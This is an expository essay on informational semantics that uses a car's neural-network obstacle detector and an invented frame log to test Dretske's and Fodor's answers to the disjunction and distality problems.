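# What an obstacle detector's output means: informational theories of content and the disjunction problem

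## The detector, its false alarms and the disjunction problem

Informational semantics is a family of theories in the philosophy of mind and language. They hold that a symbol's content depends on what its occurrence causally or statistically indicates. A symbol's content is what it represents, and so what must be the case for its use to be correct. Put crudely, the concept of a dog is about dogs because dogs cause people to think it. Philosophers have worked on these theories since the late 1970s, mainly to explain how thoughts can be about things, and have struggled throughout to account for mistakes. A fox in bad light can also make someone think "dog". If causes settle content, it is not obvious why the concept doesn't mean "dog or fox", in which case someone who took the fox for a dog would not be wrong. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem.

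The same problem arises for things much simpler than a mind. Suppose a neural network in a car, a program that engineers have trained on example images, emits the symbol "obstacle_ahead" when there is an obstacle on the road, and sometimes also when there is only a shadow or a plastic bag. Engineers will count the shadows and bags as false alarms. This assumes that the symbol means "obstacle", but it is surprisingly hard to say what gives it that meaning.

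### The detector and the example log

Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, describe an autonomous vehicle as a loop of four parts. A sensor, such as a camera, produces readings. A perception network turns each reading into an estimate of the vehicle's situation, a controller turns the estimate into a command, and the dynamics of the vehicle turn the command into a new position and speed, after which the cycle repeats. Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, give the loop a mathematical form for a detector with only two possible outputs. Nested into one line, it runs:

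next x = f(x, c(h(g(x, v)))).

Here x is the true state, including, for instance, the car's speed and its distance from whatever lies ahead. The camera g turns x, with some noise v, into an image y. The network h turns y into an output z, which is 0 or 1. The controller c turns z into a command to the brakes, and the dynamics f yield the next x. The detector symbol "obstacle_ahead" occurs when z = 1, and each occurrence is called a firing. Because z is the controller's only input, a firing has the same effect on the brakes whether a lorry or a shadow produced it.

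A verifier is a tool or method that proves a stated property of a mathematical model of a system. For a braking car, the property may be that the car stops before it reaches the obstacle, as in the emergency-braking example of *Closing the Loop* (2026). The controller and the dynamics are fairly easy to model, but the camera and the network are not, because, as Watson and colleagues point out, perception networks can have billions of parameters and nobody has a good mathematical description of a real sensor in changing light. Modelers therefore often replace the camera and the network with a simpler perception model. *Closing the Loop* uses a generative network whose inputs are the distance from a stopped obstacle and four small numbers that vary from step to step. Watson and colleagues use frequencies. For each true state, they count how often the network gives each output and divide by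 the number of readings taken in that state.

The log below is an invented example of such a count, with round numbers. Each of its 10,000 frames (single camera images) falls into exactly one of four classes.

| What is on the road | Frames | Firings | Share of frames with a firing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle | 1,000 | 950 | 95% |
| *of which: car* | *600* | *598* | *99.7%* |
| *of which: other obstacle* | *400* | *352* | *88%* |
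| Hard shadow only | 500 | 100 | 20% |
| Drifting plastic bag only | 100 | 60 | 60% |
| Clear road | 8,400 | 0 | 0% |
| Total | 10,000 | 1,110 | 11.1% |

The log contains 160 false alarms (firings with no obstacle present) and 50 misses (obstacles without a firing). Both figures depend on whether a drifting bag counts as an obstacle. Here it does not, because a car can drive through it and braking hard for it has no benefit. Someone else might count it, since a bag, unlike a shadow, is a solid object in the car's path. The same images and network outputs would then give 100 false alarms and 90 misses.

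### Meaning that allows for error

Grice (1957), in *Meaning*, distinguished two uses of the verb "mean". If certain spots mean measles, then the patient has measles, and nobody can consistently add that he doesn't. Grice called this natural meaning. Three rings on the bell of a bus mean that the bus is full, but one can consistently add that the conductor made a mistake and the bus is not full. Grice called this nonnatural meaning. Smoke is the stock example of natural meaning. If there was no fire, the smoke did not mean fire, so natural meaning cannot be false.

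By this test, a firing in the example log does not naturally mean that there is an obstacle, since 160 firings came without one. Within the log, a firing naturally means that there is an obstacle, a hard shadow or a bag, because at least one of these was present at each of the 1,110 firings. But this reading is useless to people who want to be able to call an alarm false, since it makes no firing in the log false. They need a kind of meaning more like that of the bus bell.

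The bus bell, however, gets its meaning from people, as do the percent sign and the red octagon of a stop sign. Philosophers call such content derived, and they call content underived if it doesn't depend on an arrangement among people. Adams and Aizawa explain in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* that causal theorists want to explain content that is both underived and nonnatural. A thought about dogs, for example, does not get its content from a convention, yet it can be false. The theorists also want to explain such content without using the notions of meaning, aboutness or intention, because using them would assume what they set out to explain.

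The symbol "obstacle_ahead" seems to have only derived content. An engineer picked the name, and could have picked "class_7" without changing when the symbol occurs or what the brakes do. Fodor (1984) would have agreed. In *Semantics, Wisconsin Style*, the essay that gave the disjunction problem its name, he held that only sentences in the "language of thought", an inner code in which he believed people think, represent in their own right. Everything else, in his view, represents through the beliefs and desires of those who use it. Applying informational semantics to a detector therefore goes further than Fodor went, but there are precedents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions attempts to apply the same apparatus to the alarm cries of vervet monkeys and the mating calls of toads, without appealing to what the animals think. A detector is also a convenient test case because the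 causal and statistical relations on which these theories rely can all be counted.

### From Stampe to Fodor

Dennis Stampe's 1977 paper, "Toward a Causal Theory of Linguistic Representation", did much to start the modern discussion. Stampe was arguing against the view that a representation is a kind of picture, which stands for whatever it resembles. A photograph of Judy resembles her identical twin, Trudy, just as much, but it is a photograph of Judy because she was in front of the camera. Fodor adds further reasons for preferring causation to resemblance. Resemblance runs in both directions and representation doesn't, since a sitter resembles her portrait without representing it. Causation is also as respectable a part of the natural order as anything is, whereas one may wonder whether resemblance depends only on the observer.

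A causal theory still needed a way to pick out the causes that determine what a thought is about. A blow to the head may make someone think of dogs, but no one would conclude that the thought is about blows to the head. In *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981), Fred Dretske replaced the bare causal link with a relation from the mathematical theory of information. Three years later, Fodor argued that neither the causal account nor Dretske's allowed for error, though he still thought the approach was the best hope for a scientific account of belief and desire.

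His worry begins with the point that only what actually happens has effects, so a picture can resemble a unicorn but can't be caused by one. Suppose a symbol has its truth condition (the state of affairs that would make it true) because that state of affairs caused it. Then whenever the symbol is caused in this way, the state of affairs obtains and the symbol is true. On this theory, a symbol would have a truth condition only on occasions when that condition is satisfied.

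The natural reply is to define content by types instead of single occasions. Symbols of type R generally depend on situations of type S, so R means S. Occasionally something else causes an R, and these "wild" occurrences are false. Fodor answers that the wild occurrences have causes too, of some type T. Since some Rs occur with S and others with T, R correlates better with "S or T" than with either alone. If a symbol's content is whatever it correlates with best, R means "S or T", so the occurrences caused by T are true and no occurrence of R is false.

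In the example log, an obstacle is present at 950 of the 1,110 firings, or 85.6 per cent. "Obstacle or shadow" holds at 94.6 per cent of them and "obstacle or shadow or bag" at all of them. Roche and Sober, in *Disjunction and Distality*, observe that "correlation" in Fodor's argument means only the probability of the condition given the symbol. On this measure, a disjunction of mutually exclusive causes always scores higher than each of its parts, because it holds whenever any one of them does. Statisticians use the word differently, and on another measure a different condition may score highest. Fodor's version of the argument applies to theories that assign content according to what is present when the symbol occurs.

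In *Psychosemantics* (1987) he put the demand on a causal theory more exactly, in a passage that Roche and Sober quote. Two different situations can each be sufficient to cause a symbol. In one sort of case the symbol has a disjunctive content, "A or B". In another its content is just A, and the occurrences that B causes misrepresent. A satisfactory theory has to leave room for both. Roche and Sober themselves drop the requirement that each cause be sufficient, which suits the detector, since four hard shadows out of five produce no firing. Let B be the proposition that the symbol occurs, and X and Y two candidates for its content. They assume:

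- 1 > Pr(X or Y) > Pr(X and Y) = 0, so that X and Y exclude each other and do not exhaust the possibilities;
- Pr(B and X) > 0 and Pr(B and Y) > 0, so that the symbol occurs sometimes with X and sometimes with Y.

A theory can handle the disjunction problem, in their sense, if there is at least one case satisfying these assumptions in which, given that the content is one of X, Y and "X or Y", the theory selects X. The probabilities must be objective, because degrees of belief would bring in states that already have content. The frequencies in the log can be used as these probabilities. With "obstacle" for X and "shadow or bag" for Y, Pr(X or Y) is 0.16, Pr(B and X) is 0.095 and Pr(B and Y) is 0.016, so the log meets both conditions. Failing this test is a serious problem for a theory, because a single favourable case, however far-fetched, is enough to pass.

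Stampe had already proposed ruling out unwanted causes by letting only what causes a symbol in normal conditions fix its content. A tree adds a ring each year if the weather is normal, so he suggested that the number of rings represents the tree's age, even though a drought may upset the count. For the detector, one might specify an overcast sky and still air as normal conditions, which would exclude shadows and flying bags and leave obstacles as the only causes.

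Fodor had two objections to this. First, it doesn't explain why the rings should represent the tree's age rather than age together with normal weather. Second, even if rings that form in normal conditions do represent age, that does not settle what is represented by rings that beetles have gnawed into the wood. Likewise, even if firings under an overcast sky mean "obstacle", it doesn't follow that firings in bright sun do, and those are the ones in dispute. Bright sun is hardly abnormal, either. Fodor thought that people have firm views about normal conditions only where a device is *for* something. A voltmeter with corroded terminals that reads zero is misreporting the voltage, because measuring voltage is what it is for. But it is for measuring voltage because somebody intended it to be, so the account relies on derived content again.

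### The object or the image

Appealing to normal conditions does not solve a second problem, the distality problem, which is to explain why the symbol means the object in the world and not the image or sensor state in between. Light from the obstacle reaches the lens, the sensor converts it into an array of pixel values, and the network computes the symbol from that array. Even in the best light, the pixel values cause the symbol as much as the obstacle does.

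Some writers treat the disjunction and distality problems as one. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, call both the "disjunction problem" when they argue that similar internal states in different large AI models do not yet show what those states represent. Roche and Sober distinguish the two. In the disjunction problem, the rival content is a weaker description of the same moment, "X or Y" instead of X. In the distality problem, it is another link in the causal chain, either a cause of X or an effect of X that causes the symbol.

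Their formulation takes a chain of four links: a distal cause, X, a proximate cause and the symbol. For the detector, these might be a lorry losing its load, a crate on the road, an array of pixels and the detector's firing. Each link raises the probability of the ones after it, and each of the two middle links "screens off" the ones before it. For example, once it is settled whether the proximate cause has occurred, information about X makes no further difference to the probability of the symbol. A theory handles the distality problem if, in at least one such case, it selects X as the symbol's content over the distal and proximate causes.

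The proximate rival is a strong candidate for the content of the detector's symbol. Let the image pattern be the set of all pixel arrays that make the network emit the symbol, whatever in the world produced them. By definition, the detector fires when and only when an array in this set is present, so the match is 1,110 out of 1,110 in both directions. Cars, the most reliable trigger on the road, produce a firing in 598 frames out of 600 but account for little more than half of all firings. If a symbol's content is whatever it correlates with most closely, then "obstacle_ahead" is about pixels, and a firing at a shadow is true because an array in the set was present.

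Suppose a theorist can rule out the image as what the symbol means, leaving only things on the road as candidates. Take one of the 100 frames in which the symbol occurred when a hard shadow lay across an empty lane. If the symbol means "obstacle", that firing was false, as were 159 others. If it means "obstacle or shadow or bag", all 1,110 firings were true, and the detector can be faulted only in other ways, such as for producing no symbol in 490 of the 1,600 frames where one of the three was present. The images and the braking are the same on both readings, so they don't settle whether the firing at the shadow was an error or a correct report of "obstacle or shadow or bag".

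## Dretske's proposal: certain information and a training period

To decide whether the firing at the shadow was an error, one needs a rule that takes the circumstances in which a symbol occurs and returns its content. Dretske built his rule from the mathematical theory of communication, which measures how much one event reveals about another. The theory works with averages over all the signals that a channel might carry. In a summary of his 1981 book, Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, objected that what a message says can't be averaged. There is no average of the news that his grandmother has had a stroke and the news that his daughter is getting married. He therefore kept the theory's conditional probabilities and used them to define what a single signal conveys. A signal r carries the information that s is F when

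Pr(s is F | r, k) = 1 and Pr(s is F | k) < 1.

For the detector, r is a firing and s is the road ahead. The letter k stands for whatever the receiver already knows about the possibilities. Suppose a chess player hears only that the opponent's knight has not gone to a certain square. If she knows that pieces block all but one of its other possible squares, she also learns from the message where the knight is. The detector's controller has no such background knowledge, so k can be ignored here. The second condition then requires only that s might have failed to be F.

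The relation must also hold because of some law or regularity. If your phone rang whenever mine did, but only by coincidence, its ringing would still carry no information about who was calling me.

### Why the probability has to be 1

Dretske gave three reasons for requiring certainty, which seems too strict. One is that with a lower threshold, a signal could carry two pieces of information without carrying their conjunction. If the threshold were 0.9, a signal could carry the information that s is F and the information that s is G, each with a probability of 0.91, but not the information that s is both, because the probability of both might be below 0.9.

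Another reason is that information has to be preserved when it is passed on. If C carries the information that B, and B carries the information that A, then C should carry the information that A, just as a photocopy of a photocopy still shows the original text. Dretske called this the xerox principle. Any threshold below 1 violates it. If the probability of A given B is 0.91, and the probability of B given C is also 0.91, the probability of A given C may be only about 0.83, and ten such links could reduce it to 0.39. The principle also matters in a car, because information about the road has to pass through the image and the symbol before it reaches the brakes.

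Dretske's remaining reason was that any lower threshold would be arbitrary and would break the link between information and knowledge. Nobody can know that a ball is red merely because it was drawn at random from a bag with 94 red balls and 6 white ones. The example log illustrates the arbitrariness. An obstacle is present at 0.856 of the firings, so a firing would carry the information that there is an obstacle if the threshold were 0.85 but not if it were 0.9.

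In *Probability and information*, a commentary on Dretske's summary, the philosopher Patrick Suppes called the demand for probability 1 a mistake, though not one that ruined the general plan. Other theorists have since worked with probabilities below 1, but Dretske kept the requirement of certainty. If the probability of F given the signal is 1, the signal doesn't occur without F, so the information it carries can't be false. Dretske accepted this, writing that false information is no more a kind of information than a decoy duck is a kind of duck.

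### What a firing carries

A signal usually carries many pieces of information. If it carries the information that something is a square, for example, it also carries the information that the thing is a rectangle. A theory of content must choose among these pieces of information, and Dretske did so by distinguishing analog from digital coding. A photograph of an apple shows that it is an apple, but also shows its colour, its size and the orange beside it, which the statement "that is an apple" leaves out. On Fodor's reading, a symbol carries a piece of information in digital form if that is the most specific information the symbol carries about s, and this information is roughly the symbol's content. One of Dretske's examples is a computer program that recognises the letter A by discarding the size, orientation and colour of each letter and producing a single label. An obstacle detector similarly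 discards much of the detail in images of roads and produces labels.

With the frequencies of the example log as probabilities, the candidates come out as follows.

| Candidate content | Probability before any signal | Probability given a firing | Does a firing carry it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle | 0.10 | 0.856 | No |
| Obstacle or shadow | 0.15 | 0.946 | No |
| Obstacle or shadow or bag | 0.16 | 1 | Yes |
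| Obstacle or shadow or bag or clear road | 1 | 1 | No |

The last candidate fails because it was already certain before the detector fired. The most specific information about the road that a firing carries is therefore "obstacle or shadow or bag". This is the firing's content, so no firing in the log is false. Using finer classes wouldn't make any of them false either. If the 100 shadows that set off the detector all had sharp edges, and no other shadow did, the content would be "obstacle or sharp-edged shadow or bag", which is more specific but still true at every firing.

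Even this disjunctive content has a probability of 1 only because the log is invented and we treat its frequencies as the true probabilities. In a real log, 8,400 frames of clear road without a firing would be compatible with a true rate of about one firing in 2,800 such frames (a standard rule of thumb divides three by the number of trials). A single firing on a clear road would then lower the probability of the disjunction below 1, and the symbol would no longer carry even the disjunctive content.

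### Holding conditions fixed

Dretske foresaw the objection that hardly anything in the world has probability 1. He answered that people never count every possibility when they judge an instrument. The spring in a voltmeter could weaken, or someone could tamper with the leads. Engineers still treat a good voltmeter as a noiseless channel, because they hold such things fixed while they ask how the pointer varies with the voltage. Dretske called this fixed background the channel conditions. He compared this to calling a room empty without counting the dust, and admitted that what may count as background is partly a practical question.

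Making normal conditions in Stampe's sense, an overcast sky and still air, part of the channel would likewise raise the probability of an obstacle given a firing to 1. But rescuing "obstacle" this way conflicts with Dretske's own examples. He held that you can't see that Jimmy has come home if it might be his twin, Johnny, even if Johnny rarely comes home at that hour. Hard shadows fill one frame in twenty of the log and are much more like Johnny than like a broken spring.

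Fodor's objection about tree rings and normal weather also applies here. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states it in terms of dogs seen under good lighting. For the detector, the question is why the symbol should mean "obstacle" and not "obstacle in good light". If it meant "obstacle in good light", a firing at a lorry in harsh sun would be false, even though the lorry was there. Dretske has a partial answer. Given the fixed conditions, good light has probability 1 before any firing, so by his definition a firing doesn't carry the information that the light is good. But the probability of the conjunction "there is an obstacle and the light is good" is below 1 beforehand and rises to 1 with a firing, so by the letter of the definition a firing does carry that information.

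The probabilities also don't determine which conditions to fix. Fodor gives the example of a coin in his pocket, whose diameter varies slightly with the temperature of the air and with that of his body. If either temperature is fixed, the diameter tracks the other, but there is no reason to say that the coin represents one of them and that the other is background. The same problem arises with the detector's log. If we fix the absence of obstacles instead of the weather, 9,000 frames remain, with 160 firings, all at a shadow or a bag. Relative to that background, a firing carries the information that there is a shadow or a bag, with probability 1. Almost everyone would prefer the background that yields "obstacle" because they already know what the detector is for.

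### The training period

Dretske used learning, rather than channel conditions, to explain false belief. Blue ink on a map means water, even where the mapmaker has put it on dry land by mistake, because its function is to carry that information. Mapmakers gave the ink this function by convention, and Dretske proposed that structures in the brain get their functions through learning. A teacher shows a child birds and things that are not birds, and corrects the child's mistakes, until a structure in the child's brain responds to the information that a thing is a bird. If the child later sees an aeroplane and says "bird", the aeroplane has triggered a structure that developed to carry information about birds, and the child has a false belief. As Roche and Sober put it, Dretske restricts the demand for probability 1 to the training period, so that afterwards the symbol can occur without its object.

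Fodor called Dretske's appeal to a training period "ingenious but hopeless". He thought that no principled line separates learning a symbol from using it once learned. Children go on correcting their use of words for years, using them sometimes rightly and sometimes wrongly. Dretske's theory needs a sharper line, because it makes the difference between truth and falsity depend on when training ended. Fodor also objected that the proposal covers only learned symbols, so innate symbols could never be false. This second objection matters for a theory of the mind but hardly for a detector, whose responses to images all come from training.

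Fodor's main objection concerns cases that could have arisen in training but did not. Suppose a pupil makes no mistakes in training, producing the symbol for all the obstacles and for nothing else. After training, a shadow appears and the pupil produces the symbol. If the shadow had appeared during training, it would presumably have triggered the symbol then too. Once such possible cases count, training established a link with "obstacle or shadow", and the later use of the symbol is true. Dretske could not easily refuse to count them because, by Fodor's account, he had counted them himself when discussing a planet that has both ordinary water and XYZ, a different substance. Dretske held that someone there who learned the word "water" only from samples of XYZ would still mean "H2O or XYZ" by it.

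The obvious reply is that a teacher would have corrected the response to the shadow but not the response to the obstacle. Fodor thought that neither he nor Dretske could accept this, because content would then depend on how the teacher intends to reward responses rather than on how the symbol correlates with the world, and a causal theory may not assume intentions.

### What changes when the pupil is a network

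Dretske remarked that, as far as he was concerned, how a child comes to recognise birds was a miracle. It is less mysterious how a network learns to recognise obstacles. In the usual procedure, people label each training image "obstacle" or "no obstacle". A program compares the network's output with the label and adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine the network's output, to reduce the mismatch. After many rounds, the engineers freeze the weights and install the network in the car.

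This considerably weakens Fodor's complaint about the end of learning. A network with frozen weights stopped training at a definite time, and nothing that happens on the road afterwards changes how it responds to a given image. Engineers may later train a new version on new images, but that version will have its own stopping date. The choice of date may be arbitrary, perhaps made because money ran out or because the error rate had stopped falling, but it still sharply separates training from use.

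The objection about what would have happened is in one respect stronger for a network. Fodor could only presume that the shadow would have triggered the symbol during training. A network with the same weights normally gives the same output for the same pixels, so an image that makes it fire on the road would also have made it fire if shown just after the last adjustment. But if the engineers had included the image from the start, labelled "no obstacle", training would have adjusted the weights against it, and the finished network might not have fired at it. The link that training would have established therefore depends on when the shadow is supposed to have appeared.

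Shadows may also have been in the training data as labelled negatives. In that case, we don't need to speculate about what a teacher would have disapproved of, because the corrections took place and anyone with the training records could count them. The program that made them computed a difference between two numbers and changed the weights accordingly, without having any intentions.

The training period does not clearly solve the problem for networks. Dretske required that, during training, the object be present every time the symbol occurs. Networks often still make some mistakes on their own training images when training stops. If the final results on the training set looked like the example log, the probability of an obstacle given a firing would be 0.856 in training as well, and the most specific information would again be "obstacle or shadow or bag". A large network can sometimes fit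 every training image without error, which meets the requirement for those images. But no data set contains every shadow. The shadows that set off the detector on the road may be of a kind that nobody photographed, and Fodor's argument applies to them unchanged.

Dretske's own test for what a learner has learned gives a similar result. All water contains oxygen, so to tell whether a child has learned "water" or "thing with oxygen in it", Dretske suggested showing the child rust or air, which contain oxygen but are not water, and seeing whether the child responds. The same test for the detector is to show it shadows, and it responds to one in five. By this standard, the network has become sensitive to some property that obstacles share with certain shadows. Dretske allowed that training may produce only an approximation to the intended concept, to be refined later, but he didn't say how close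 the approximation must be before a response to something outside that concept counts as a mistake in applying it.

The labels came from people. If they had labelled drifting bags as obstacles, the same program would have adjusted the weights in the opposite direction. So the training still depends on the teacher's intentions, which enter when someone sorts the images rather than when the program makes a correction. Whether a meaning that people assign this way is good enough for a detector is a separate question from whether Dretske's theory can do without it.

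### The function of indicating

In his later work, Dretske relied less on the training period and more on the idea that a state has a function it can fail to perform. Dretske (1984), in *Aspects of Cognitive Representation*, defined a representational system as one whose function is to indicate, through its states, how things stand with something else. A tachometer represents engine speed, and a doorbell represents whether someone is pressing the button. He distinguished what a system represents from how it represents it. A person who mistakes a bush for a crouching animal has, in his terms, a crouching-animal representation of a bush. The firing at the shadow would likewise be an obstacle representation of a shadow. This describes the mistake well, provided that the symbol's function is to indicate obstacles.

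In a 1986 paper, which Feser (2010) discusses on his philosophy blog, Dretske addressed where this "supposed to" comes from. He compared functional meaning with Grice's natural meaning. When a faulty doorbell rings by itself, the ring does not naturally mean that someone has pressed the button, but people still take it to mean that, because the doorbell's function is to indicate it. The doorbell gets this function from the people who use it. Dretske suggested that other functions are natural and arise from biological needs, giving the example of a sensory mechanism in marine bacteria. In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), he added individual learning as another natural source of functions. An internal state already indicates some condition, and through learning it comes to control a movement because it indicates that condition. It then has the function of indicating it.

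Functions allow for error, since a thing can fail to perform its function. But Fodor had already pointed out an awkward consequence of tying content to functions. If a mechanism's function is to produce a symbol in a certain situation and only then, it can produce a false symbol only by malfunctioning. This fits the doorbell, which rings by itself because of a wiring fault. When the detector fires at a shadow, however, no part of it has broken, and the network does the same computation as it did for the last lorry. One can still call the firing a malfunction, because the detector ought to fire only at obstacles. But that standard comes from the detector's designers, just as the doorbell's comes from its users.

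The 1988 version was meant to avoid this, but it brings back an older difficulty. A state can't be given a job for indicating obstacles unless it does indicate them, and if indicating requires certainty, the detector's symbol never did. During training it indicated "obstacle or shadow or bag", as it still does on the road. Slater (1990), in *Naturalizing Semantics*, argued along these lines that learning together with a natural meaning that doesn't change over time fails to make misrepresentation possible. Godfrey-Smith (1992), in *Indication and adaptation*, also concluded that Dretske's attempt to combine correlation with function fails, though he thought parts of the failure pointed towards a better theory. A defender could relax the requirement and say that a state which indicates obstacles fairly well can acquire the function of indicating them perfectly. That seems sensible for a detector,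 but it gives up the certainty Dretske insisted on in 1981.

A recent criticism concerns the start of learning. In *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, Wu (2026) asks how a physical system that represents nothing comes to represent anything, and uses Dretske's theory to illustrate the difficulty. Wu argues that a system must already have the right causal and functional organisation to acquire the function of responding to an indicator, and that this organisation is part of what the theory should explain. Lynne Rudder Baker had already accused Dretske of a similar circularity, and a Virginia Tech thesis, *Meaning, Functions, and the Promise of Indicator Semantics* (1996), defended him.

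Before the first round of training, the detector's network had an output, a program was ready to compare that output with a label, and the engineers planned to connect the output to the brakes. One can describe all of this as wiring and arithmetic without assuming that the output already meant something, so the objection seems too strong here as a charge of strict circularity. But Wu also requires that a representing system be able to go wrong by a standard within its own organisation, not merely in an observer's judgement. Training provided something like this standard, because the program registered each mismatch between output and label. The loop that runs in the car has no label to compare with the output, so nothing registers a firing at a shadow as a mistake.

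## Fodor's proposal: wrong causes depend on the right one

Nothing in the car registers a firing at a shadow as a mistake, so something else must make it one. Fodor looked for this in the relations among a symbol's causes. He published his theory in *Psychosemantics* (1987) and refined it in *A Theory of Content and Other Essays* (1990). It starts from the observation that mistakes depend on correct uses. Foxes sometimes make people think "dog" because they can look like dogs, but they wouldn't if dogs didn't make people think "dog". The reverse is not true, since someone who learns to tell foxes from dogs will still think "dog" when she sees a dog. Fodor called this relation asymmetric dependence and used it to define content.

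### The conditions

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reduces the theory to three conditions, which together are enough for a symbol to have a certain content. The detector's symbol means "obstacle" if:

- it is a law that obstacles cause the symbol;
- whenever something other than an obstacle actually causes the symbol, its power to do so depends on the power of obstacles to do so, and not the other way round;
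- this dependence holds at a single time, so that if obstacles lost their power to cause the symbol, the other causes would lose theirs at the same moment.

A "law" here need not be a law of physics or free of exceptions. In *Naturalizing Meaning*, a master's thesis on Fodor's theory, Rønning (2008) gives the example of the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two lines of equal length look unequal. It is presumably a law of psychology that people see the lines this way, although nobody knows which brain mechanism is responsible. "Obstacles cause the symbol" could likewise be a law even though the detector misses 50 obstacles in 1,000 and nobody can work out the mechanism from its weights. In 1990 Fodor also required the right cause to have actually produced some occurrences of the symbol. The detector meets this requirement because obstacles caused 950 of the firings in the example log.

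If the conditions hold, shadows and bags trigger the detector only because obstacles do, the symbol means "obstacle", and the 160 firings without an obstacle are errors. This also rules out the rival content "obstacle or shadow". If the engineers stop shadows from triggering the symbol, obstacles still trigger it, but it is no longer true that both do. If they stop obstacles from triggering it, the symbol loses its connection with obstacles and its connection with the disjunction. The connection with the disjunction therefore depends on the connection with obstacles, and not the reverse.

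Fodor's theory requires neither Dretske's certainty nor any particular frequency. If the car had spent its time on an avenue of bare trees, and the log contained 10,000 frames of hard shadow instead of 500, the detector would have fired at 2,000 of them at the same rate of one in five. That is more than twice as many firings as at obstacles, so about two firings in three would be false. The symbol would still mean "obstacle". Rønning calls this the robustness of meaning, since a symbol keeps its content whatever causes it on a given occasion.

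The clause requiring the dependence to hold at a single time rules out dependence that is only historical. Pavlov's dogs salivated at a bell only because they had first salivated at food, but salivation doesn't mean "food". The encyclopedia adds the case of someone who comes to apply a symbol to dogs solely by observing foxes. Similarly, engineers might train a detector's network entirely on computer-drawn crates and then install it in a real car. Real crates would trigger the symbol only because drawn ones once did, but nobody would conclude that the symbol means "drawing of a crate". Because of this clause, Fodor also doesn't have to say when training ended, which is a difficult question for Dretske.

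### Two tests on the detector

One can try to turn the conditions into tests with a thought experiment, whose results are invented. In the shadow test, engineers retrain the network until no shadow triggers it, then check whether obstacles still do. In the obstacle test, they start again from the original network, alter it until no obstacle triggers it, and check whether shadows still do.

| After the shadow test, do obstacles still trigger it? | After the obstacle test, do shadows still trigger it? | What this would suggest |
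|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Shadows depend on obstacles. The symbol means "obstacle", and firings at shadows are errors. |
| Yes | Yes | Neither depends on the other. The symbol means "obstacle or shadow". |
| No | No | Each depends on the other. The conditions select neither. |
| No | Yes | Obstacles depend on shadows. The symbol means "shadow", and firings at lorries are errors. |

In the shadow test, obstacles may trigger the symbol less often, though most engineers would probably expect no change. Engineers commonly reduce false alarms by adding photographs of troublesome shadows, labelled "no obstacle", to the training data. But if a network has learned to recognise cars partly by the dark strip underneath them, learning to disregard dark strips on asphalt will make it miss some cars. Under Fodor's conditions, a law either holds or fails, whereas a detection rate can drop from 95 per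 cent to 80 or 60, and it isn't clear at what point obstacles would have stopped triggering the symbol.

The obstacle test is harder to carry out. If the engineers label every image "no obstacle", the network can match all the labels by never firing. Shadows then no longer trigger it, but neither does anything else, including causes that never depended on obstacles. To keep the network firing at something, the engineers must label some images "obstacle". If they choose images of shadows, they train the network to give the response they are testing for. If they leave shadows out of the retraining, the result will depend on how long they train and which weights they allow to change.

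Retraining may also replace the symbol with a different one. If a teacher persuades a child to stop using "dog" for dogs, the child now has a different word that sounds like the old one. Similarly, the retrained network would still have an output called "obstacle_ahead", but this output would occur in quite different circumstances and might have a new content, or none. The network's response to shadows would then be little evidence of what the symbol meant before. Retraining also takes many rounds, during which the response to shadows may disappear for unrelated reasons, while Fodor's condition concerns what would happen at once.

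Engineers can avoid retraining by adjusting only the threshold. Suppose the network computes a score between 0 and 1 for each image, the symbol occurs when the score is above 0.5, and shadows never score above 0.8, while many obstacles do. If the engineers raise the threshold to 0.8, shadows no longer trigger the symbol, but many obstacles still do. If they raise it until no obstacle triggers the symbol, no shadow does either. This is the asymmetry Fodor wanted. But the same method gives the wrong result for crates and cars, which are both obstacles. If crates never score above 0.9 and some cars reach 0.99, a threshold of 0.9 stops crates from triggering the symbol but not those cars, whereas a threshold that stops all cars also stops all crates. By the same reasoning, crates trigger the symbol only because cars do, so the symbol means "car" and applying it to a crate is an error.

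Fodor would not have accepted any of these tests as a definition. Rønning quotes a 1990 passage in which Fodor held that laws connecting properties are more basic than facts about what individual things would do in other circumstances. He added that we can know that a law relates two properties while knowing little about which of those facts follow from it. On this view, an unexpected result may be due to a bad test rather than a missing dependence. That is reasonable in general, but for the detector it is hard to think of better evidence than these tests. If neither retraining nor changing the threshold can show whether the detector's response to shadows depends on its response to obstacles, Fodor needs to explain what could.

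### A flipped bit

Adams and Aizawa objected in 1994 that electrodes in the brain, or a dose of a hallucinogen, could presumably produce whatever brain event serves as someone's symbol for dogs, whether or not dogs could produce it too. Such a cause doesn't depend on dogs, so the second condition fails. Since an experimenter could in principle trigger almost any brain event directly, the theory would give few symbols any content.

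In the car, a stray particle might flip a bit in the memory that holds the network's output, changing it from 0 to 1 on a clear road. The particle would have the same effect in a network that had never responded to an obstacle. The word "actually" in Fodor's condition partly protects the theory, because a cause that never operates doesn't count, and the example log contains no firings on clear road. But a single such flip in ten years of driving would then deprive the symbol of its content, without anyone noticing.

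A better reply would be to count only causes that act through the camera and the network. This is easier for a detector than for a brain, because a detector has a documented boundary between the network and the memory where its output is stored. A sensor fault falls on the network's side of that boundary. If a column of pixels sticks at full brightness and the network fires because the column resembles the edge of a lorry, Fodor can treat the firing in the same way as one caused by a shadow. But the restriction has to be justified without appealing to what the symbol is for, which rules out the obvious justification, that the camera is how the detector is supposed to find out about the road.

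### The image pattern as the more basic cause

A more damaging objection, which Fodor discussed in 1990, is that his conditions make the image pattern, rather than obstacles, the symbol's content. The image pattern is the set of all pixel arrays that make the network fire, and obstacles affect the network only by producing arrays in this set. If the engineers break the link between the arrays and the symbol, obstacles no longer trigger it. If they instead break the link between obstacles and the arrays, for example by painting every obstacle to match the road behind it, obstacles no longer trigger the symbol, but any array in the set still would if it turned up. Obstacles' power to trigger the symbol therefore depends on the arrays' power to do so, and not the reverse. The dependence also holds at a single time. Statistical theories tend to give the same content, and if the symbol means the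 image pattern, no firing in the log is false.

The encyclopedia's version of this argument assumes that dogs cause the symbol through a single kind of sensory projection, which it calls unrealistic. Fodor's reply relied on that assumption being false. People think of dogs because of a bark, a tail behind a sofa, a paw print in the snow or a neighbour's remark, and nobody could complete the list. Fodor denied that a law can connect an open-ended list of alternatives with a symbol. The items belong on the list because of their connection to dogs, so the law has to be about dogs.

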